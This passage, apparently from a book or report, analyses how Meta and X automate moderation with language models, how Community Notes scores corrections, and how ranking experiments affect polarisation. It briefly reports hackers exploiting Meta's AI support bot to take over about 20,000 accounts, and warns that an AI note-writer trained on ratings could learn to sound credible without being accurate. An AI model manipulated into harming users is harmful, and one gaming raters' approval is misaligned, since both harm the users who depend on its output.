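Meta was also automating a check on its own product teams. New features and ranking changes had needed approval from staff who looked for risks to privacy, children and the quality of information. In May, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) described internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still assess some projects, including ones with new risks, but the product team would generally decide whether to ask for this.

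Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and was auditing the results. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, went further, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that staff write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete users' data, that software applies the rules, and that anything they do not cover goes to a person.

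Both accounts could be accurate. If staff write a rule and software applies it to 100 projects, people have made the decision in one sense, but nobody has looked at the projects. Applying rules this way may well be safer for data deletion than relying on staff to remember each requirement. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, also thought automation could cut duplicated work if people kept checking it.

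The approach is less suited to risks that depend on how users will react. In 2018, for example, publishers and political parties responded to Facebook's MSI metric by posting more provocative material. A questionnaire would have revealed that risk only if someone had already thought to ask about it. The documents showed that Meta was considering the approach for youth safety and for integrity matters such as violent content and falsehoods.

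Letting product teams answer the questions also creates a conflict of interest. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that these teams were not evaluated mainly on privacy, and that some past self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Matt Motyl described a similar conflict at Instagram Reels, where safety staff needed the product team's consent. A useful test would be for experienced assessors to examine a random sample of projects the software had approved, without seeing its verdict, and count the serious risks they found.

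### From contractors to language models

By 2025 Meta was also testing large language models as moderators. These models are trained on huge amounts of text and can apply a written rule to a post. At first Meta used them partly to take posts out of review queues when a model classified the posts as harmless with high confidence.

Meta (2026) announced a much larger role for AI moderation systems that March, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*. Over the next few years, it planned to rely less on contractors and deploy the new systems wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods. It said early versions had caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found. In another test, they found twice as much forbidden sexual solicitation of adults as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta said people would still write the rules, evaluate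 the systems and play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to replace more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of the report, adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the reason for the change and pointed to quality. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is misleading because the 90% refers to review tasks, not staff.

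Meta was also cutting staff, under a company-wide plan called Project OT. It considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. In May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. The cuts included integrity staff, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). The night before the cuts, Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for a second round in November, but Reuters could not establish why.

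Meta's internal data from the period of Project OT, which was not specifically about moderation, show why it is risky to judge automation by the volume of its output. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%.

In November, employees told the Guardian that moderation was suffering. Layoffs had cut some groups by half or two-thirds, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24. Staff said the software often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts that one employee said even people who knew someone at Meta struggled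 to get help with a complicated case.

The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. The count covers only cases the group recorded, so it may have risen partly because more people knew to report to it. The employees are good sources on staff cuts and how hard it is to get a mistake corrected, but less reliable on the overall error rate, because the cases that reach them are mostly complaints. Meta denied political bias and said users could appeal.

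### What "13% fewer mistakes" covers

Meta also answered its critics with test results, saying that on average the new systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more violations.

YouTube in 2020 caught more violations by accepting more mistaken removals, and Meta in 2025 made fewer mistaken removals by removing less. Moving the threshold for removal can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Software that caught more violations and made fewer mistaken removals on the same posts would be a real advance, because it would be better at telling violations from harmless material.

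The averages are much smaller than the gains Meta reported for sexual solicitation in March, so the gains must be smaller for some other rules. Meta's statement does not show whether the software does worse than people on any of them.

The baseline in the statement is "humans", which could mean contractors who spend less than 30 seconds on a post or specialists who know the language and the local context. The contractors are a fair comparison if the software is replacing them, but outperforming them would not show that the software can replace the specialists.

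It is also unclear what counts as a mistake. The wording suggests wrongful removals, but Facebook's contractors also lost points for citing the wrong rule when they correctly removed a post. If the test counted such errors, part of the improvement would make no difference to users.

The value of finding 10% more violations depends on how many violations reviewers were already finding. If reviewers caught 80 of every 100, the software would catch 88, and the number missed would fall from 20 to 12, a 40% reduction. If they caught 50, the software would catch 55, and the number missed would fall from 50 to 45, a 10% reduction.

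A lower error rate also doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes in total. Suppose reviewers make 100,000 decisions and get 5% wrong, which is 5,000 mistakes. If software cuts the error rate by 13%, to 4.35%, but makes 15% more decisions, it still makes about 5,000 mistakes. A platform may well make more decisions once each one costs less. The extra decisions can still be worthwhile if they catch serious violations, but users who lose their posts by mistake will see no benefit.

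An average can also hide a drop in accuracy in some languages. In the invented figures below, the software makes fewer mistakes in widely used languages but 50% more in the others.

| | Share of decisions | Reviewers' error rate | Software's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Other languages | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| All languages | 100% | 5% | 4.35% |

The overall rate still falls by 13%. Meta's claim and the employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore both be true. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how accurate they are in those languages. A proper check would have native speakers label a random sample of posts in each language, as Tonneau and colleagues did for hateful tweets, and then test both reviewers and software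 against those labels.

### What software can do better

Software that was only as accurate as human reviewers would still have advantages. It can judge a post within seconds, before many people have seen it. It can also apply the same reading of a rule to every post, whereas contract reviewers and their auditors often disagree. But if the software misreads a rule, it will repeat the mistake wherever that rule applies.

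The case for software is also strong where a platform has almost no reviewers for a language, as was once true of Facebook and Burmese. A model that is moderately accurate in Burmese is better than a queue of posts that nobody can read. When posts in a language surge, Meta can also add software capacity quickly, while hiring and training people takes time.

Reviewers could benefit too. Meta plans to use the new systems for repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would reduce their exposure to the kind of material that has traumatised many of them.

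Software can also save work by dismissing harmless posts. On the invented platform with 11 million flagged posts a day, most of them harmless, a language model that correctly dismissed half of the harmless ones would shrink the queue to about 6 million. The platform would then need about 16,600 reviewers on duty instead of 30,500. The company could spend some of the saving on giving reviewers more time for each post, rather than cutting costs by the full amount.

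The Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, said in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could advance several aims the Board had pursued for years, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. They also warned that AI still struggled with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that it might not keep up with fast-moving crises. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones.

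### Labels, audits and appeals

Reviewers also produce information that the software needs. Meta's language models learned from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. A test that uses similar reviewers' decisions as the right answers will count any mistakes the models learned from reviewers as correct.

The training also goes out of date because people invent new slang and code words, often to avoid detection. Rosen said in Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020) that people always had to "measure and help to tune" automation. With fewer reviewers, Meta will have fewer fresh examples to train its models on. If it fills the gap with the models' own decisions, it will train them on their past errors as if those were correct.

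Audits also need people, but far fewer than full review does. Suppose reviewers are wrong 5% of the time and software is wrong 4.35% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, auditors would need to check about 16,500 decisions by each. At a minute per decision, that would take 550 hours. Repeating it in 80 languages would take 44,000 hours, or about 30 people working for a year. Checking each decision twice would double this, but a company of Meta's size could easily afford it.

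Finding qualified auditors would be harder than paying for them. Each of those languages needs an auditor who can read it and knows the local context, and a company that ends its contracts may lose the few people who qualify. The auditors' training also matters. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and violent material rose largely because improved training and procedures had changed how reviewers labelled the sample. They probably now counted as violations some posts that earlier labellers would have passed as harmless.

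Appeals provide a third kind of information. In 2020, the rising success rate of appeals was the clearest public sign that YouTube was removing too many harmless videos. YouTube had assigned extra staff to decide these appeals quickly. If a model decides appeals against its own removals, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes, and the resulting low success rate will look like evidence of accuracy. Meta's March announcement promised that people would play a key role in deciding appeals over disabled accounts, but made no such promise about appeals over single posts.

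Attackers can also manipulate software that deals directly with users. In June 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to get into about 20,000 Instagram accounts. In the same March announcement, Meta had presented the bot as a way to report harmful posts and follow appeals.

### When reviewers follow the model

A company can keep people in the process and still lose their judgement to automation bias, which grows as software becomes more reliable.

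Suppose a model judges 1,000 posts and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who looked at each post afresh would notice 30 of those mistakes. If the same reviewer accepts the model's suggestion without really looking nine times out of ten, they will notice about three. The *override rate*, the share of suggestions that the reviewer changes, falls from 3% to 0.3%. It falls because the reviewer has mostly stopped checking, but managers could easily take it as a sign that the software has improved.

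Reviewers are sometimes right to follow the model. If the model is right 95% of the time and a reviewer only 90%, a reviewer who always agrees with it will make half as many mistakes as one who ignores it. But the reviewer who always agrees adds nothing to the decision, so the platform should not count the result as human review.

Deferring to the model does more damage in an audit, because if auditors see the model's answer first and tend to agree with it, they will underestimate its error rate and nobody will know to fix the problem. The simplest safeguard is to have auditors record their own decision before they see the model's. A platform can also mix in posts that the model is known to get wrong and count how often reviewers catch the mistakes.

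Auditors also need a random sample of the posts that the software dismissed. Once Meta's models take a post out of the queue as harmless, even reviewers who judge independently can correct that decision only if a user reports the post or an audit includes it.

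## Community Notes: review by users on X and at Meta

As platforms automated reviewers' work, X and then Meta also moved some of the judgement to their users. In a system called Community Notes, volunteer contributors write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's drafts. A note appears under the post only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Contributors have no revenue or growth targets, so they avoid the conflict of interest that weakened many of Facebook's internal checks. But the company still decides how to count their ratings and whether a note affects a post's reach.

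### From Birdwatch to the end of Meta's US fact-checking

Twitter started Community Notes on 25 January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch. Professional fact-checkers could not keep pace with misleading claims, and many users distrusted the fact-checkers. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a Twitter paper, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. In the pilot's first 45 weeks, 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes.

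Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its roughly 7,500 employees within days. The company, which he renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its safety staff worldwide by about 30% between the takeover and May 2023. The number of engineers working on safety fell from 279 to 55. Over the same months, the company changed the name of its user-review system from Birdwatch to Community Notes and extended it beyond the United States. Twitter had designed the system before the cuts, so it did not begin as a substitute for the lost staff.

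Meta followed on 7 January 2025, announcing the end of its American fact-checking programme, under which it reduced the reach of posts that outside organisations rated false. Mark Zuckerberg said the programme had come to involve "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). When a reporter asked President-elect Donald Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's past threats, he answered "Probably" (OPB, 2025, *Meta says it will end fact checking*). That is only Trump's guess, although Meta had let political risk influence enforcement before. Community Notes formally replaced the programme that April.

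### How the algorithm scores a note

If the platform simply counted votes, the larger or better-organised side would win. Birdwatch's first algorithm had this weakness because it recommended any note that at least 84% of raters called helpful. Researchers pointed out that coordinated groups could abuse it. Twitter replaced it with a *bridging algorithm*, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Platforms can use the same principle to rank a whole feed.

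In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The algorithm tries to reproduce every rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The constant reflects how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and leniency is how much more or less readily one rater does so than the rest. The rater's and note's positions are points on an axis of disagreement, which the algorithm learns from past ratings alone. If one group keeps approving notes that another group keeps rejecting, the two groups end up on opposite sides of zero. The product of the two positions raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is the approval that the other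 three parts cannot explain.

The algorithm adjusts these numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. In 2022 the penalty on the helpfulness term was five times as heavy as the penalty on positions. The algorithm therefore attributed as much approval as it could to shared viewpoints, and only the rest to the note's helpfulness. A note appeared if its helpfulness reached 0.40, was labelled "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and needed more ratings if it fell in between. The algorithm then dropped contributors whose early ratings often differed from these first results, and ran again. X has since changed parts of the system.

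In the invented example below, the constant is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and half of the possible viewpoints are at +1 and half at −1. The example ignores the penalty, which would barely change the results.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" votes from raters at +1 | 80 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| "Helpful" votes from raters at −1 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All "helpful" votes | 80 of 100 | 30 of 40 |
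| Note's position | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Result | Stays hidden | Appears |

For note A, the predicted rating has to be 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Position adds 0.5 on the first side (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1) and subtracts 0.5 on the second (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0). For note B, the average rating is 0.75 on both sides, which is 0.2 + 0.55, so the prediction doesn't depend on position. Note A has more votes and a higher share of approval, but all its support comes from one side.

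The axis doesn't have to be political. An expert told the Oversight Board that contributors in some country might divide mainly over a football star, in which case the algorithm would learn to bridge that divide. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board also warned that a single axis works poorly in societies with several overlapping divisions. Two large groups that disagree about most things may share a prejudice against a minority, and the algorithm would treat their agreement on a hostile note as a sign of quality.

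In a Twitter survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed some users misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with notes that the algorithm had scored highly. The notes made people about 26% less likely to agree with a tweet's main claim. In an earlier Twitter survey, Republicans, the group that trusted ordinary fact-checking least, rated notes chosen by bridging about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods. The difference among Democrats was about three points.

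### Accuracy, reposts and deletions

The notes shown publicly seem mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allen and colleagues found 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Accuracy may be lower for breaking news, where there is less published evidence to cite than there is for vaccines.

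The best evidence on how notes affect posts comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts on X for which someone proposed a note between March and June 2023. About 17% of the posts received a visible note. For each of these, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without a visible note whose views, likes, replies and reposts had followed the same path until the note appeared. They estimated the note's effect as the difference between the post and its control after that point.

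After a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes and 13.5% fewer views than expected. Measured over the post's whole life, the reductions were only 11.6%, 13.3% and 5.5%, because most of the activity had already taken place. The delay made a large difference to reposts:

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
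| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

In the slowest group, posts gained 13.6% more views than expected after the note appeared, perhaps because the note drew attention to an old post. Posts that get fast notes may also differ in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole difference between the rows. Even so, a note that arrives after two days is clearly too late to prevent much of a post's spread.

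Chuai and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different method. Miller and colleagues report the Chuai study's estimates as a 62% average reduction in the spread of misleading posts and a 103% increase in the odds that the author deletes the post. If 5% of authors would have deleted their posts anyway, that increase would raise the share to just under 10%.

### Why most notes never appear

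Only 8.3% of the notes proposed on X between January 2021 and January 2025 appeared, according to research that the Oversight Board cites. The average delay was 26 hours. Another analysis found an average delay of 65.7 hours after the original post, so a typical note probably appears after most of the audience has seen the post.

Many of the hidden notes were bad, but some were accurate. In one study the Board cites, accurate notes never appeared on 74% of the misleading posts for which contributors had proposed them. A true correction of a partisan claim can stay hidden just because one side won't rate it helpful. In a submission to the Board, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism, said well-sourced notes on politically charged events often stayed hidden. Roughly half of the notes were about lighter subjects such as culture and lifestyle.

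The system can be especially weak during a crisis. At the height of the riots that followed a knife attack in Southport, England, in 2024, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts, only one of which received a note. The accounts collected more than 430 million views, though not all of the posts were necessarily false. In October 2026 the rating company NewsGuard found that X's notes had missed the vast majority of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections, including some that Musk had promoted (The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026)).

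Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the system, chose to miss good notes rather than show bad ones, because a misleading correction would damage trust in all the others. That is reasonable for a tool that adds information to a post. It is much harder to defend if the tool is the platform's main protection against false claims, because the high threshold for showing a note then leaves the most divisive claims uncorrected.

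Research cited by the Board found that a coordinated minority of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes they targeted. In the invented example, if seven of note B's 40 raters, all at −1, switch their votes to "not helpful", its helpfulness falls to 0.375 and it disappears, even though more than half of the raters still approve of it. At Meta, new ratings can remove a note for two weeks after it first appears, which gives organised groups time to act. Meta's safeguards include random admission from a waiting list and checks on phone numbers, and the company told the Board it had found no coordinated manipulation so far.

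The system also relies on unpaid work. On X a small group writes most of the notes, and the Board cites evidence that the share of authors who stay active is falling, partly because people lose interest when their notes never appear. Raters are scarce too. A note on X effectively needs ten ratings to appear, but in June 2026 more than half of the undecided notes had fewer. Bulk submissions use up some of the raters' attention. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA, 2025) found that the most active English-language contributor looked like a bot. It had submitted more than 43,000 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams, and 3.1% of them appeared.

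Contributors also depend on professional fact-checkers. Fact-checking organisations are among the sources that notes on X cite most often, and Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on already documented falsehoods were especially likely to cite them. Meta may therefore be weakening a source that its own contributors need by ending its payments to American fact-checkers.

### What a note leaves unchanged

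A note adds information to a post but leaves it in place. It can't deal with threats or images of child abuse, which platforms still have to remove. European regulators can act against X over illegal material whether or not a note appears. Meta says it still removes misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm or disrupt elections.

Notes have no direct effect on ranking at Meta either. In its request for the Oversight Board's advice, Meta (2025) said that a note would not lead to a strike or reduced reach, even during a crisis. Meta presents this as a benefit because contributors can add context without punishing anyone. Under the old programme, however, a "false" rating also reduced a post's reach, which protected people who would never have read the correction. A note may still reduce reach indirectly by lowering a post's predicted engagement, which could explain part of the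 fall in views on X.

Meta's contributors can't add notes to advertisements, so they have no way to correct the scam ads that its paid teams failed to remove.

### Notes written by software

X has tried to overcome the shortage of writers with AI. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included X staff, proposed that language models could write notes as long as only people rated them. X admitted the first AI writers in September 2025. According to Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, the number of notes an AI writer can write each day depends on its score. The score is its number of helpful notes minus its number of unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

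The number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% in the year to September 2026. In June, one AI writer, the company's own Community Writer, produced 41% of the proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Its notes received only 22% of contributors' ratings, partly because it withdraws drafts that get poor early ratings. No person had proposed a note on 42% of the posts where one appeared.

Results on quality were more mixed in an experiment on X. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that 13% of their AI writer's notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. But only 1.1% of the AI notes were rated "not helpful", compared with 4.1% of human notes. The AI notes were at a disadvantage because they arrived later and so collected fewer ratings. The AI writer's success rate was still higher than that of about 85% of individual human writers, presumably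 because a few very successful people raise the human average.

All of these figures measure whether raters like the notes, not whether the notes are true. The Community Writer's developers trained one of its models on past ratings to write notes that people find helpful. Such a model could learn to sound balanced and well sourced without becoming more accurate, an example of Goodhart's law, and busy volunteers may not open the links to check. Having experts check a random sample of AI notes, as Allen and colleagues did with notes on vaccines, would show whether this is happening.

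AI writers may also do little for contested subjects. The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note and skips most of the rest. In the largest feed it searches, it sends only 17% of posts to the writing stage. This saves raters' time but favours posts that people will probably agree on.

A company's model now drafts most of the notes that X's users see, but human raters can still veto any note. In February 2026 X went further with Collaborative Notes, in which its chatbot Grok writes a draft and contributors suggest improvements (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). At Meta, contributors may use AI for help, but a person must submit each note. The Oversight Board saw risks in letting AI submit notes, because attackers could tune a model to favour a narrative while appearing neutral.

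### Meta's results so far

In September 2025 Meta had more than 70,000 contributors, who had written over 15,000 notes. Only 6% of those notes, about 900, had appeared (heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications*). A year later the company reported 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and said 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July 2026.

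Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats the 50,000 as published notes and compares them with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-checking label in 2025. The EU is a bigger market, but he thinks the main reason for the gap is that software copied each fact-checker's label onto matching posts. Meta's notes can now spread in a similar way. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, they can be added only to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, and only if contributors agree.

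Meta says Community Notes now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did. That may well be right, but the notes go to different posts from the ones fact-checkers choose. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

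The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide American vote since the change. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes from the month before polling day, about a quarter of which concerned US politics. Some notes corrected posts by politicians, which Meta's fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag. But many offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

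Outsiders cannot yet calculate what share of Meta's notes now appear or how long they take to appear. Meta told the Oversight Board it would publish data comparable to X's, but in November 2026 it offered only a page with about 40 helpful notes from the previous day.

Meta is nevertheless preparing to expand Community Notes. In September 2026 it began tests in 16 Latin American countries, where for now it will keep its fact-checkers and show no notes to the public. The Board had advised against introducing notes in countries with protracted conflicts, repressive governments or a history of organised disinformation. The International Fact-Checking Network objected to the inclusion of Nicaragua and Venezuela, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta says it will start replacing fact-checkers in these countries once it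 is confident that notes work well, but it has not said how quickly notes must appear, or what share of false claims they must cover, to meet that standard.

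## Experiments with ranking for something other than engagement

Researchers and platforms have tested feeds that rank posts by something other than predicted engagement, such as what users say they want to see. Unlike Community Notes, these feeds change the ranking rules. The tests help show which ranking targets make a feed less hostile or more useful, and how much less people would use the app if a platform adopted them.

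### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking picks the posts people want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in shuffled order.

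The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the ranked political tweets to the chronological ones. The ranked feed made people happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

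The team then built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but may also have contained more posts the person already agreed with. Nobody used this feed, so the study cannot show whether people would have kept coming back to it.

### Chronological feeds during the 2020 election

A chronological feed does not use engagement predictions. In 2020 Andrew Guess of Princeton University and co-authors, working with Meta, gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a mostly chronological feed for three months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, and that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

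*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change had no detectable effect on political attitudes, including polarisation. Related trials that removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources had no detectable effect either.

Critics later objected that Facebook had emergency election measures in place during part of the trial. Several of these measures demoted posts, which affects a ranked feed much more than a chronological one. The comparison group may therefore have seen less content from untrustworthy sources than usual. Suppose these sources normally get 3% of views, the emergency measures cut this to 2%, and a chronological feed gives them 3.4%. The trial would show a 70% increase, but the increase over Facebook's normal ranking would be only 13%.

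The trial is still good evidence about the two feeds that people had during it, since the objection doesn't undermine the randomisation. It is weaker evidence that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects users from bad sources or has no effect on their attitudes. Facebook's ranking includes scores for quality even outside an emergency, so the trial didn't compare a chronological feed with pure engagement ranking.

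### Changing feeds from the user's browser

Outside researchers can now run these experiments without a platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how a browser extension can intercept posts before they appear and reorder them with little delay.

In a 2025 study, Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to move hostile political posts lower in people's X feeds for ten days. They measured polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the opposing party shrank by 2.1 points. This shows that a ranking change can affect how people feel about their opponents, but ten days is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

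Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They tested five ranking methods, three chosen from a competition for new methods and two of their own. Their main sample was 9,386 American adults, who agreed to install the extension but did not know which feed they were given.

Several of the methods were forms of *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that people on different sides value or that encourage constructive discussion. Community Notes favours corrections that people on different sides value. Facebook staff had looked at this approach for ranking comments in 2020, and found that comments liked by politically mixed audiences tended to be much better than those liked by one side.

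| Method | Change to the feed | Polarisation | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, but not significantly | Up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, outrage and attacks on groups | Down 0.042 standard deviations | Up |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Lower, but not significantly | Up |
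| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, but not significantly | Down |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources, up to 15% of the feed | Down 0.044 standard deviations | Up |

Averaged over the five methods, the thermometer gap shrank by 1.5 points. Polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction was equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth. People in the test groups spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. Showing less hostile posts therefore did not obviously reduce use of X. The experiment did not measure advertising revenue, so the full cost to a platform is unknown.

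Users liked the new feeds slightly less, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. A feed can evidently make people less hostile without making them happier with it, so choosing what to rank for partly means choosing whose judgement to follow. Platform staff who decide that users should be less polarised are overruling some of those users' preferences, as they also do when they rank by engagement.

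The statistical evidence for this result is not very strong. The team tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. But the team registered its analysis in advance, all five methods gave results in the same direction, and the result resembles Piccardi's. The sample leaned Democratic, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

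The real effect of such a change could be larger, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It also could not change what publishers and politicians write. The parties that reported becoming more negative after Facebook's 2018 change might become less negative if a whole platform stopped rewarding attacks, but an experiment on 9,386 people can't test that.

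### Why likes can stand in for replies

A platform could keep its current target and change how it combines the predictions it already makes. Li and Gao traced part of the spread of misinformation on X to its weighted sum of predictions. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies, whatever the weights. A reply usually takes some thought, unlike a like or repost, which takes one click. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement on tweets linking to unreliable sites, compared with 46% on those linking to reliable ones.

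They propose a gate, which multiplies the usual score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the predicted replies and quote posts:

new score = usual score × σ((R − θ) / s)

R is the part of the score that comes from replies and quote posts, θ is a threshold, and s sets how sharply the gate opens. The function σ is close to 0 when R is far below the threshold and close to 1 when R is far above it. The invented example below uses X's 2023 weights, with θ = 0.15 and s = 0.05.

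| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like, repost and reply | 40%, 10%, 0.5% | 6%, 2%, 2% |
| Points from likes and reposts | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Points from replies (R) | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Usual score | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Gate | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| New score | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Post A ranks first under the usual formula and far behind post B under the gate.

Li and Gao tested the gate in a simulation of X's 2023 ranking, calibrated on 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the ranking weights did little to narrow the gap between how far unreliable and reliable sources spread, and sometimes widened it. The gate shifted exposure away from unreliable sources without reducing engagement.

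*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* has a title that can mislead, because tweets linking to unreliable sites in its data got only about a third as many views on average as those linking to reliable ones. The paper claims that tweets linking to unreliable sites got more exposure than they would have under a rule that required replies.

The larger weakness is the assumption that replies are thoughtful. Facebook's 2018 change rewarded comments, including the many that came from quarrels. If X introduced the gate, people who spread false claims could learn to provoke replies, and the simulation doesn't model that.

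### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

People who oversee a feed also have to consider what the ranking model learns from their interventions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in spring 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they had been shown one of the videos.

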